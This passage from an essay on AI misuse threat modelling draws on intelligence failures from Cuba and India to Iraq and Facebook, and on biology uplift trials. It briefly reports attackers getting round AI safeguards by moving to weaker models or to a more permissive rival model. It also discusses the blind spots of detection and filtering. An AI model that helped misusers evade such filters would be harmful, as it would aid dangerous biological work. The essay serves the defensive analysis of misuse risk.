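3. Collect information about those signs. In July 2001 an FBI report described possible terrorist interest in flight training in Arizona. In August the authorities arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after he behaved suspiciously at a Minnesota flight school, and CIA leaders received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". It had no effect on warning, because the system was not looking for such signs.
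4. Prepare defences, or at least arrange an earlier warning. Airlines could have hardened cockpit doors and trained crews for a different kind of hijacking.

The commission concluded that these methods had not failed against al-Qaeda. Except for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, officials had hardly tried them.

The example makes the method look easier than it is, because the commission already knew which attack had happened. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more theory among tens or hundreds of thousands of threats. Jervis also cautions that analysts who become more imaginative in general will get many ordinary cases wrong. Routine imagination is most useful when it leads to defences that work in several scenarios. For instance, a hardened cockpit door obstructs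 both a hijacker who wants hostages and one who wants to crash the plane.

### Where warnings break down

A service can fail to collect evidence, misread it, keep it from the people who need it or do too little about it, and each failure needs a different remedy. More intercepts would not have helped the analysts of 1973, who already knew about the mobilisation. The last column of the table gives hypothetical equivalents at an AI developer.

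| Failure | Historical case | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Before September 2001 nobody told agencies to watch for terrorists in flight training | Attackers use a downloaded model, which the developer cannot monitor |
| Analysis | In 1973 the CIA took preparations for war for exercises | Reviewers take an attacker's questions for coursework |
| Communication | The CIA received a report that a future hijacker had flown to Los Angeles, but apparently never told the FBI | Staff ban an account without telling the people who write the adversary model |
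| Response | Neither president acted against al-Qaeda between the bombing of the USS *Cole* in October 2000 and September 2001 | Managers read a warning and wait for proof |

Betts puts most of the blame for major failures on leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. In The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence*, Jervis attributes this to presidents wanting clear answers, because they have to sell their policies to the public and need to sleep at night. In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling adds that everyone may assume somebody else is taking care of a danger, and that people tend not to act until they are sure, which is usually too late.

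### Hindsight in the investigations

Investigators of an intelligence failure already know what happened, which makes them prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. Davis points out that this bias leads critics to exaggerate how well they would have done in the analysts' place, and the 9/11 Commission opened a chapter of its report with a warning about it.

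Jervis finds that many investigations treat a wrong answer as proof of a bad method. They also tend to study only failures, so if everyone agreed before a disaster, investigators may blame the agreement. Jervis suspects that analysts agree just as often before a success. Memory is unreliable too. The CIA analysts he interviewed about Iran remembered what they had thought but were often badly wrong about when they had thought it, sometimes after only three or four months.

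The story of X, Y and Z deserves some of the same suspicion. The supervisor gave his account in 1984, eleven years after the war, and the real sequence may have been less tidy. Dated notes from 1973 would be better evidence.

Davis proposes a scorecard for assigning blame. Analysts are at fault if a method in regular use would have produced a sound judgement and they didn't use it. Managers are at fault if other priorities kept a good method out of regular use, and leaders are at fault if politics did. If no available method would have worked, he blames history. The scorecard is fairer than blaming analysts for every surprise, but the investigator still has to judge what a method would have shown at the time, and hindsight can distort that judgement too.

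### How well does the comparison fit AI developers?

The developer of a hosted model can read what its adversaries type, which the CIA could not do in 1973, but it also has far more noise to sort through. Suppose 100 of a service's 100 million users are dangerous, and a monitoring system catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 90 dangerous users and about 100,000 harmless ones. Investigators would have to examine more than a thousand accounts for each dangerous user they found, and many requests would still be ambiguous after review.

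Developers of hosted models can also act on weaker evidence than a government can. They can tighten a filter for a week and then loosen it, whereas mobilising an army disrupts a country's economy and may alarm its neighbours. They can also hire people to attack their own model, while nobody could test Sadat's willingness to fight. These are good reasons for a developer not to wait for Z. False alarms still do harm, since a stricter filter turns away harmless customers, and safety staff who keep raising them could end up in Elazar's position.

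Al-Qaeda before 2001 is a closer comparison than Egypt for most of the people who misuse AI. The CIA knew who Sadat was and roughly what forces he had, but an AI developer may never have heard of its attacker, who could be one person with a new account.

In one of the best-known recent intelligence successes, the US correctly anticipated in autumn 2021 that Russia would invade Ukraine. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, it did so only after obtaining specific intelligence on Moscow's plans. AI developers can't expect that kind of information, because they have little access to secret intelligence unless a government shares it, and an attacker who plans offline leaves nothing in the developers' logs.

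In 1962, the analysts assessing Soviet intentions in Cuba knew that President Kennedy would welcome a reassuring answer, because he hoped to run for re-election as a peace candidate. They wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union would not install nuclear weapons there. Davis believes that knowing what leaders want to hear can influence analysts without their noticing, although they usually deny it. Similarly, people who assess misuse at an AI company know that delaying a release would cost the company revenue, so they may lean towards a reassuring answer without any instruction from management.

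That influence is hard to prove. Jervis doubts that political pressure explains the error about Iraq, partly because intelligence services in countries that opposed the war made it too. For a similar comparison in AI, assessors with no stake in a release could judge the same model against the same attackers as the company's own staff. If both groups were equally reassuring and both turned out to be wrong, a shared assumption would be a more likely cause than financial interest.

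## What happens when analysts assume that attackers think as they do?

Assessors often share the assumption that the adversary reasons as they do. Heuer defines mirror-imaging as filling gaps in one's knowledge of the other side by assuming that it will act as one's own country would in the same circumstances. An analyst who begins a sentence with "if I were running the Indian Government" is mirror-imaging.

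Analysts who assume that an adversary thinks as they do usually know a good deal about that adversary. Davis, whose essay Bruce reprinted, describes them reading speeches and biographies, studying reports from spies and questioning people who have met the leaders. They resent the charge of mirror-imaging, and Davis thinks their efforts are "usually good enough". But some gaps in their knowledge always remain. Because people want a coherent explanation, analysts fill the gaps with what would make sense to themselves, and the whole explanation can then look as if it came from evidence.

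The risk is greater when the analyst knows little. In 1977, US intelligence had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many officials dismissed it because South Africa had no enemy against which a nuclear weapon would be much use, but the country later admitted that it had built six bombs. Heuer reports that those who knew least about South Africa were especially inclined to dismiss the evidence. In 1973, by contrast, experts were misled by how much they knew about Egypt's normal behavior.

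### Cuba and India

In September 1962, US analysts wrongly judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, because doing so seemed out of keeping with Soviet practice and far too dangerous. An American spy plane photographed the missile sites in October.

Many of the analysts had spent years studying how the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made decisions, but according to Davis, the CIA learned only later how the choice had looked to him. His generals wanted him to reduce the large American lead in nuclear weapons, and the alternatives to Cuba were costly, including a crash building programme that might have destabilised the Soviet economy. Khrushchev thought that refusing his generals would endanger his hold on power more than ignoring American warnings would. The analysts had wrongly assumed that he would see a confrontation with the United States as his greatest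 danger. They made this mistake despite the large number of people involved. Sherman Kent, who was in charge of the estimate, believed that at least a thousand intelligence professionals had contributed to it.

India surprised the United States with nuclear tests in May 1998. The Bharatiya Janata Party, which had just come to power, had told voters that it would add nuclear weapons to India's arsenal. American analysts still assumed that fear of US economic sanctions would deter the new government from testing. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure, blamed an "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set". The sanctions were real, but the analysts had expected India to give them as much weight as Washington did.

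### Iraq and Aum Shinrikyo

After the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors discovered that Iraq had been enriching uranium with large electromagnets. American scientists had used this method for the Hiroshima bomb and then largely abandoned it, because other methods needed far less electricity. Western experts considered it obsolete and were not looking for it. But much of the technical literature had been public for decades, and Iraq could make many of the parts itself, without foreign purchases that might have revealed the programme.

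The experts were right that the method was slow, and by the time of the war Iraq had made far too little enriched uranium for a bomb. But they wrongly assumed that Iraq would choose the method an American engineer would consider most efficient. Unlike an American engineer, Iraq had to hide the work from foreign suppliers.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Few security officials had thought a religious group was likely to make chemical weapons. Richard Danzig and colleagues studied the cult's weapons programmes for the Center for a New American Security, a US research organisation, and interviewed imprisoned members. In *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), they conclude that the biological programme failed, although the cult had money and trained scientists, while the chemical programme was even more capable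 than the subway attack suggested. The cult's strict hierarchy made both programmes easy to start but distorted members' assessment of them, and members continued despite repeated accidents.

Outsiders who expected Aum to run its research like a normal laboratory would have overestimated the biological programme, because they would have assumed that the scientists noticed and corrected their failures. They would have underestimated the chemical programme if they also expected Aum to give up after dangerous accidents, as sensible people would.

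### Four assumptions about people who misuse AI

Staff at an AI company can easily imagine an attacker as someone like themselves, a technically able person who works efficiently, wants to avoid arrest and has a clear goal. Recent cases of misuse give reasons to doubt each part of this picture. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable operations for the report, so they show what some attackers do but not how common each type is.

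Attackers may not take the route that an analyst would consider most efficient. Anthropic found that a researcher outside the United States had spent several weeks planning bird flu experiments with Claude, over thousands of messages. The company's filters blocked this kind of work on its better models, so the researcher used two of the weakest. Anthropic judges that they gave limited, mostly clerical help. Still, a developer that expected every serious user to insist on the best model or go elsewhere might have stopped monitoring its older, weaker models.

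Staff may also assume that attackers share their skills. This can make attackers look more dangerous than they are, because people who work with AI models every day know how to get good answers from them. It can also hide a danger, because a programmer who knows no biology may not realise how much a trained biologist could do with an incomplete answer.

Attackers also differ in how much they fear being caught. One suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment, exposed the address of one of his own servers and registered a website name imitating the French national police. Anthropic banned accounts connected with a platform that resold access to AI models in countries Anthropic doesn't serve, but the operator returned within days under new identities. Safeguards that rely on fear of being identified do little against someone who is careless, feels out of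 reach or expects bans as a routine part of business.

Finally, staff may expect someone who seeks help with a biological weapon to want mass casualties. All five biological cases that Anthropic describes involved working scientists, and the company does not claim that any of them intended harm. Some wanted help with grant applications. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying that people do not announce a plan to kill everybody "in a comic book kind of way".

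The person using an AI model may not know what the work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. Most of its thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive research. A filter for hostile intent would have passed their questions, since most of them had no hostile intent.

### Overestimating an adversary

In 2002, Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, deliberately left it unclear whether he had weapons of mass destruction. He had none, but Davis explains that he was less afraid of Americans believing he was armed than of what Iran might do if it knew he wasn't. To an American official, it would have made sense for a ruler without such weapons to prove it and avoid an invasion. Anyone who assumed Saddam reasoned this way would have taken his evasiveness as a sign that he had them.

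AI developers can overestimate attackers in a similar way if they test a model with well-written questions and assume that an attacker would get the same answers. Anthropic has argued that quiz scores are not enough to judge a model's biological risk, and that tests should involve real people and resemble the feared scenario. Researchers do this with human uplift trials, which give one group an AI model, withhold it from another and compare the results.

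### Two trials with novices

The two largest biological trials of 2026 seem to contradict each other. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI gave novices a large benefit on questions and coding tasks that people can do at a computer. (This is a different Zhang from the author of the six-attribute code for attackers.) Researchers from Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran that trial with partners at Oxford and Berkeley. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports no significant benefit on its main measure. In that trial, Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, gave novices in a real laboratory tasks resembling the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence.

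| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 novices: 10 from fields such as English and philosophy, 47 with science backgrounds and programming experience | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| AI models | Mostly from the first half of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 | The same generation, with GPT-5 added for the last two weeks |
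| Main measure | Accuracy across eight sets of tasks | Completion of three core laboratory tasks |
| Without AI | About 5% | 6.6% (5 of 76 people) |
| With AI | Over 17% | 5.2% (4 of 77 people) |
| Pay | Hourly for most people doing written tasks, with no reward for good answers | Hourly, with a bonus for completing the protocol |

The "fourfold" improvement that people often quote from the first trial is an odds ratio of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose about three and a half times. Novices with AI also scored higher than experts on three of the four question sets with expert results, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. On many tasks the models did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

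The laboratory result is less certain than it looks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that so few people finished that one or two lucky participants could have changed it. The confidence interval runs from a 76% fall in the completion rate to a rise of more than two and a half times. The group with AI got further through 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. 69% of that group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the group without AI, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. After combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but their range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes no benefit.

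Differences between the tasks may explain much of the contrast. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. The trials therefore support different conclusions about an attacker who needs information and one who has to carry out a procedure.

Before the laboratory trial, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of novices would finish without AI and 27% with it. They overestimated how many novices would finish and, as far as the trial can show, how much AI would help. Experts know which questions to ask and can often recognise a wrong answer, but the novices often could not. Of the novices with AI, 40% never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

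### Why did the novices fail?

Many people took the laboratory result as evidence that biology depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill learned at the bench rather than from a text. Scientists who spent years acquiring this skill may see it as the main obstacle for everyone else.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), researchers at SecureBio and RAND, tested this explanation against the participants' conversations and notebooks. In one task, people had to choose materials on a computer before using them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that about four in five had failed at the bench. However, many had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, so the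 success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%.

The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The researchers cannot show that the people with the wrong materials would otherwise have succeeded, but a developer should still not rely on the 2025 result to assess a current model. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also from SecureBio, argue more broadly in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, a safeguard that depends on attackers being clumsy is weak.

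Developers' own trials are often much smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that two trials Anthropic ran in 2024 and 2025 had 30 and 8 participants. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either Reflection's Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3. Reflection acknowledged a small sample and a significant outlier, but concluded that neither model gives novices material help. That conclusion is too strong, because a small sample could easily miss a real effect, and comparing two AI models cannot show how much either adds to an internet search.

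### Volunteers and motivated attackers

Random assignment makes the two groups in a trial comparable, but it doesn't make either group resemble attackers. The volunteers in the laboratory trial were diligent, attending 37 of 39 sessions on average. But they could not study at home, ask anyone for help or continue after eight weeks, all of which a determined attacker could do. On the other hand, Active Site gave its volunteers a fully equipped laboratory and the necessary materials, and they had nothing to hide. An attacker would have to find a laboratory, obtain supplies and avoid suspicion.

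Stronger motivation could raise or lower uplift. Someone who practised for months might get much more from a model than a volunteer with four hours of training, but might also find the information without AI, which would make the model's contribution smaller. In one set of tasks in the Scale AI trial, the researchers gave the volunteers the key scientific paper, and those with AI did no better than those without AI. Mistakes in the instructions and some refusals by the models make that result less reliable, but it is what one would expect if AI mainly helped people find the right source.

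Hong and colleagues found that volunteers who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. People who were struggling may have asked more questions, so this result does not prove that effort is useless. A longer trial that paid generously for success would give better evidence about persistence, though money would still be a poor substitute for hatred or religious conviction as a motive.

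The choice of novices as trial participants is a separate problem. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its older models were meant mostly to keep novices from recreating known biological weapons, because tests showed that those models could not meaningfully help experts with dangerous research. It can no longer be sure that its current models are equally limited. Novices still matter because there are so many of them, but developers also need trials with experts. Researchers could give trained biologists two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, and compare each person's results. This would work better than comparing small groups, because experts differ so much in what they already know.

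### When is it reasonable to assume rationality?

Kent defended the Cuban estimate in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) by arguing that Khrushchev, not the analysts, had misjudged the situation. Khrushchev did have to withdraw the missiles. Analysts who expect sensible behaviour will be wrong when an adversary blunders, but they would be wrong more often if they always expected blunders. Heuer accepts that mirror-imaging may be the only option when analysts have no evidence of what the other side is thinking, but says they should never put much confidence in the result.

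Kent's defence is weaker if Khrushchev's decision made sense given what he feared. Rational people can choose differently because they have different aims, information and constraints. Khrushchev was worried about his generals, Saddam about Iran, and Iraq's engineers about foreign suppliers. If analysts had known about these concerns, they could have assumed that all of them were rational and still predicted their choices. Assuming that adversaries are rational fails when analysts also assume that adversaries share their aims.

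The assumption therefore works best against attackers whose aims are simple and who quickly learn what succeeds. Criminals who want money are the clearest example, since those who keep losing it tend to stop or change their methods. The reseller platform that Anthropic banned also behaved as a business would. When Claude refused requests from the platform's customers, the developer began sending those requests to a competitor's more permissive model. An economist who knew nothing about the people involved could have predicted that. The assumption is much less reliable for a lone extremist or a group like Aum, whose leader could keep a failing project going for years.

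Analysts also need to notice when evidence contradicts the assumption. Abraham Ben-Zvi, whose work Heuer describes, studied five failures to foresee a surprise attack. He found that whenever general beliefs about what the adversary wanted conflicted with specific reports of preparations, the general beliefs prevailed. Because he studied only failures, his cases cannot show how often such reports are false alarms. Heuer recommends at least raising the level of alert when reports and beliefs disagree. An AI developer could do this by having staff review more accounts for a few weeks, which takes much less work than redesigning its safeguards around every strange case.

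## How do past attacks distort the next threat model?

Assessors can study past attacks to avoid assuming that attackers are like themselves. They are better evidence than guesswork, but people give too much weight to the recent and famous ones, and the record leaves out attacks that nobody noticed.

### Anchoring and availability

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people estimated figures such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The experimenters first spun a wheel of fortune in front of them to get a number between 0 and 100, and asked whether the true figure was higher or lower. For the United Nations question, the median estimate was 25% among people whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45% among those whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

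Past attacks can distort the next threat model through anchoring, which means starting from a given figure or case and adjusting too little away from it. The anchor can also be someone's own unfinished calculation. Students who had five seconds to estimate 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320.

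Availability means judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, people heard a list of well-known men and women and judged whether it had more men or more women. They wrongly chose whichever sex had the more famous names. This shortcut usually works, because common things are easier to remember, but fame and recency also make things memorable. Heuer gives the example of two CIA officers, only one of whom knew Aldrich Ames, a colleague who turned out to be a traitor. The officer who knew Ames will probably think betrayal more likely, although both work in the same agency.

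Heuer expects anchoring to affect analysts who take over a series of estimates from a predecessor. Anchoring also makes their ranges too narrow. For example, someone who thinks attackers spend about $10,000 might write "$5,000 to $20,000" without considering how much the richest plausible attacker could spend. Telling people about the bias doesn't eliminate it.

Anchoring can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Tversky and Kahneman report that people preferred a bet with a 50% chance of winning to one that required drawing a red marble at least once in seven tries from a bag with 10% red marbles. The second bet wins 52% of the time, but people's estimates stayed too close to the 10% chance of a single draw. Similarly, a system with seven independent weak points that each give an attacker a 10% chance may seem safe, even though an attacker who tries all seven has a 52% chance of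 getting in.

These are laboratory results. Heuer (1981) warns in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* that it is hard to show that a particular bias caused a particular historical mistake. He repeated several such experiments with small groups of intelligence analysts and got the same results, but did not report the figures.

### The previous generation's problem

A single vivid case can be an anchor too. According to Heuer's summary of historian Ernest May's *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973), American leaders tended to be one generation behind in foreign policy, pursuing the approach that would have prevented the previous disaster. In the 1930s they saw a repeat of the years before the First World War and chose isolation, which might have kept the United States out of that war but did not prevent the next one. After 1945 they saw Soviet communism as a repeat of Nazi aggression and chose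 containment.

May argues that leaders "seize upon the first" historical comparison "that comes to mind" and don't check whether it fits. Heuer writes that in the early years of American involvement in Vietnam, the failure to stand up to Hitler and the successful intervention in Korea came easily to mind. Vietnam later became the readily remembered example, and opponents of the 1991 Gulf War used it even though the terrain in Kuwait and Iraq suited American forces much better.

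May might have judged leaders too harshly. Many historians think containment worked, so an analogy that came to mind too quickly may still have led to a good policy. His gloomy book appeared in the year the United States left Vietnam in defeat, as RealClearWorld's *What If We Are Wrong?* (2021) points out, and recent events can influence historians as well as leaders.

Analogies also affect which dangers people notice. Lebow and Zhang (2024), in *History, Learning, and International Relations*, write that historical lessons help determine what leaders count as a threat. A company whose worst experience was a jailbreak might watch for better jailbreaks and pay little attention to customers who misuse the model without jailbreaking it.

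### Iraq in 2002

In November 1990, US intelligence judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War, it learned that Iraq's nuclear programme was far larger than any intelligence service had thought. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of an official US inquiry, calls this discovery humbling and finds that it strongly influenced estimates for years afterwards.

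In October 2002, the intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake. They jointly estimated that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, had biological weapons and probably held up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. After the invasion, investigators found no nuclear programme and no stockpiles of biological or chemical weapons.

The commission considers the analysts' original hypothesis reasonable, because Iraq had previously used chemical weapons and hidden its programmes. But over time the hypothesis "hardened into a presumption", and analysts began to demand proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. The CIA's nuclear analysts said that only specific information from a very well-placed and reliable human source could have changed their minds.

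Analysts also explained away contrary evidence. Iraq was buying high-strength aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for enriching uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the new tubes were for rockets too, analysts called this a cover story. They had learned in 1991 that Iraq was good at hiding things, so they took a lack of evidence as a sign of successful concealment.

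Jervis calls this overlearning. People who have recently been proved wrong take care not to repeat the mistake, which makes them likely to commit the opposite one. The agencies also overlearned a second lesson, which Jervis lists among the reasons they misjudged the tubes. In 1998 a commission on missile threats had criticised them for assuming that countries could not adapt products bought for other uses.

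Analysts also built new estimates on old ones without carrying the doubts forward, which the WMD Commission calls "layering". The figure of 500 tonnes rested largely on gaps in Iraq's accounts and on its production capacity. The claim that Iraq had added much of this stockpile in the past year relied on satellite images of activity at ammunition depots, but that activity was probably routine. Suppose a conclusion depends on three judgements, each with an 80% chance of being right if the ones before it are. The conclusion has a 51% chance of being right, but an analyst who treats the first two judgements as facts will put it at 80%.

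The memory of 1991 can't explain the whole error. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a US research organisation, finds that before 2002 the agencies were generally accurate about Iraq's nuclear and missile programmes and overestimated only its chemical and biological weapons. If the shock of 1991 alone had distorted the estimates, the nuclear ones should have been too high all along. The shock seems more likely to have made analysts misread ambiguous evidence when it arrived, as the tubes did in 2001. Analysts also told the commission that they leaned towards the worst case because American troops would soon have to face whatever Iraq had.

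The Carnegie Endowment suggests that analysts failed to track how Iraq's old weapons deteriorated, and may have assumed that anything not proven destroyed was still there. Saddam's son-in-law, who defected in 1995, told interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological material, but his testimony received little attention. AI developers could make a similar mistake if they add every new capability to an adversary model but never remove old ones, even after a gang breaks up or a method stops working.

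### Facebook in 2016

Facebook had the more ordinary problem of preparing for attacks it already knew. Before the 2016 US election, its security teams concentrated on hacked accounts, malware, spam and financial scams. They were good at this work. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told Congress in 2018 that before the vote they had detected a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence.

Staff at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation in St Petersburg, posed as Americans, ran pages about divisive subjects and bought advertisements. They used Facebook much as ordinary users do and did not need to hack anyone. The 2019 report by Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference, traces the agency's American operation to 2014. Facebook could easily have expected such tactics, because in June 2015 the *New York Times Magazine* described the agency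 and its hoaxes aimed at Americans.

In April 2017, Weedon, Nuland and Stamos of Facebook's security staff published *Information Operations and Facebook*. They wrote that the company had expanded its focus from hacking, malware, spam and scams to include attempts to manipulate political debate. They estimated that known operations accounted for less than 0.1% of the reach of political and civic posts in the last months of 2016.

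That estimate covered only the accounts Facebook had identified. In September 2017 the company disclosed about 470 more accounts and pages, which had spent roughly $100,000 on some 3,000 advertisements. By the end of October it estimated that up to 126 million people might have seen the agency's posts over two years. Both estimates can be true, since a post can reach many people and still be a tiny share of everything they see. But the April paper gave readers little idea of how large the campaign was.

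Early press coverage then anchored on the advertisements, but the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2019 that they were a minor part of the campaign compared with the agency's unpaid posts on Facebook and Instagram. A platform that responded only by checking political advertisers would have missed most of the activity.

Past attacks were probably only one reason for Facebook's slow response. The company also earned money from advertising and was reluctant to judge political speech, and these influences are hard to separate.

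### What incident records leave out

Many security teams begin a threat model with a catalogue of known attacks. The best known is ATT&CK, which the US nonprofit MITRE maintains, and a companion called ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems. Zhang observes that such frameworks describe behaviour people have already seen. ATLAS also includes attacks that researchers have demonstrated, so it depends less on real attacks being detected, but it still omits any attack that nobody has thought of and written up. Developers' misuse reports, such as Anthropic's of September 2026, contain only the cases the company noticed and chose to publish.

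This would matter less if all attackers were equally easy to notice. The invented figures below show what can happen when they are not.

| Attacker | Actual number | Actual share | Chance of detection | Number detected | Share of detected cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone opportunists | 600 | 60% | 50% | 300 | 83% |
| Members of criminal groups | 300 | 30% | 20% | 60 | 17% |
| State-backed operators | 100 | 10% | 2% | 2 | 0.6% |

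State-backed operators make up one in ten attackers but only one in 181 detected cases. Someone who relied on the incident record would conclude that they hardly matter.

If the developer knew the detection rates, it could correct the figures. Dividing the two detected state-backed operators by 2% gives the true number, 100. But if the developer happened to catch three, the same calculation would give 150, and if it caught two but wrongly believed the detection rate was 1%, it would get 200. It can estimate the rates by hiring testers to behave like attackers and counting how many its monitoring catches, but the testers will mostly imitate known methods.

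Better detection can also look like a rise in attacks. If the developer in the example doubled its detection rate for criminal groups, it would find 120 members instead of 60, even if the groups had not grown. US intelligence analysts made a similar mistake about Iraq. Satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites more than doubled from 2001 to 2002, but the analysts did not know how much it had grown. The WMD Commission found that they interpreted the extra images as new activity.

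Investigators also tend to find what they are looking for. In early 2002 the CIA told its officers around the world to seek information about Iraq's weapons programmes, which Jervis thinks made false reports more likely. When British intelligence heard of a new German weapon in the Second World War, it worded its questions neutrally so that agents wouldn't know what it suspected. An AI developer could similarly review some accounts that its filters have not flagged. If only 100 of 100 million users were dangerous, a random sample of 10,000 accounts would have about a 1% chance of including any of them, so it would be better to sample unflagged accounts that ask about dangerous subjects.

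Incident records can also mislead developers about warning signs. Suppose 80% of the fraudsters a company has banned used new accounts, but 80% of its honest customers have new accounts too. Account age then doesn't help the company tell them apart. Heuer recommends considering all four combinations (attackers with and without the sign, and harmless people with and without it), but incident records cover only the attackers.

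A safeguard may also get credit for an improvement that would have happened anyway. An unusually good or bad result is partly luck, so the next one is usually more ordinary. Tversky and Kahneman describe flight instructors whose trainees usually did worse after praise for an excellent landing and better after criticism of a bad one. This would have happened whatever the instructors said, but they decided that criticism worked and praise did harm. Similarly, if a company tightens its filters after its worst month for fraud, the next month will probably be better even if the filters do nothing.

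### Why not rely on imagination instead?

Despite these faults, history is hard to replace. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *How to Learn Lessons from History* (2001) argues that people have to learn from the past because it is the only data they have. The WMD Commission criticises analysts for relying so heavily on Iraq's past, but also says it would be unrealistic to ignore history or start every assessment from nothing.

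Most attackers have little reason to invent a method when an old one still works. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reported that attackers had used fewer than 4% of known software vulnerabilities. The true figure must be higher, since some attacks go unnoticed, but a company with limited staff should still start by fixing the vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used.

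Imagined attacks are also nearly unlimited in number. Jervis points out that if the September 2001 attackers had used trucks full of chemicals, people would now ask why nobody had noticed suspicious students at truck-driving schools. Heuer reports that working out a scenario in detail makes it seem more probable, so a team that spends a week on an exotic attack is likely to finish more worried about it, even if it has learned nothing new.

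These are good arguments for using the record to make short-term forecasts, but they are weaker for decisions with lasting effects. Suppose a team lists 20 new kinds of attack, each with an independent 1% chance of happening in a given year. A forecast that none will happen next year has an 82% chance of being right, and preparing separately for all 20 would waste most of the money. But over five years, the chance that at least one will happen rises to 63%. A developer deciding how many fraud investigators to hire next quarter can mostly rely on past cases, but one about to publish a model's weights can't, because the release is permanent.

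### Using history as a starting point

Heuer thinks comparisons with the past are best for suggesting possibilities and revealing differences, and that conclusions need separate evidence. It also helps to use several precedents. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt advised leaders to list both the similarities and the differences before drawing a lesson from history. For instance, an AI developer that compares itself with Facebook in 2016 would find that its attackers can also pass for ordinary customers. The differences are that the developer can read the attackers' requests and that the attackers may publish everything elsewhere.

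Assessors need separate evidence to set the upper limit of a range. An adversary model based on the forty terrorist plots behind Zhang's money tiers would describe most terrorists well, but it would underestimate Aum Shinrikyo's budget by a factor of more than a thousand. Assessors should ask how much a rich group could spend and what it could buy, even if no known attacker has spent that much.

People who revise an adversary model could also write down their own estimate before they see the old one. Heuer suggests rethinking a problem from scratch to avoid anchoring, though he admits that no experiment shows this works. He also suggests using Bayes' rule to calculate how far new evidence should move an estimate. Suppose state-backed operators are 10% of attackers, and a developer finds an attacker whose behaviour is nine times as likely from a state-backed operator as from anyone else. The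 chance that this attacker is state-backed rises to 50%, which is probably a larger change than an anchored analyst would make.

The formula does not correct a bad starting figure. If the developer took the share of state-backed operators from the detected cases in the table, it would start at 0.6%, and the same evidence would raise the chance to only about 5%. Developers therefore need to allow for the attackers they failed to detect before using their records in such a calculation.

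## How can structured analytic techniques be used to write a threat model?

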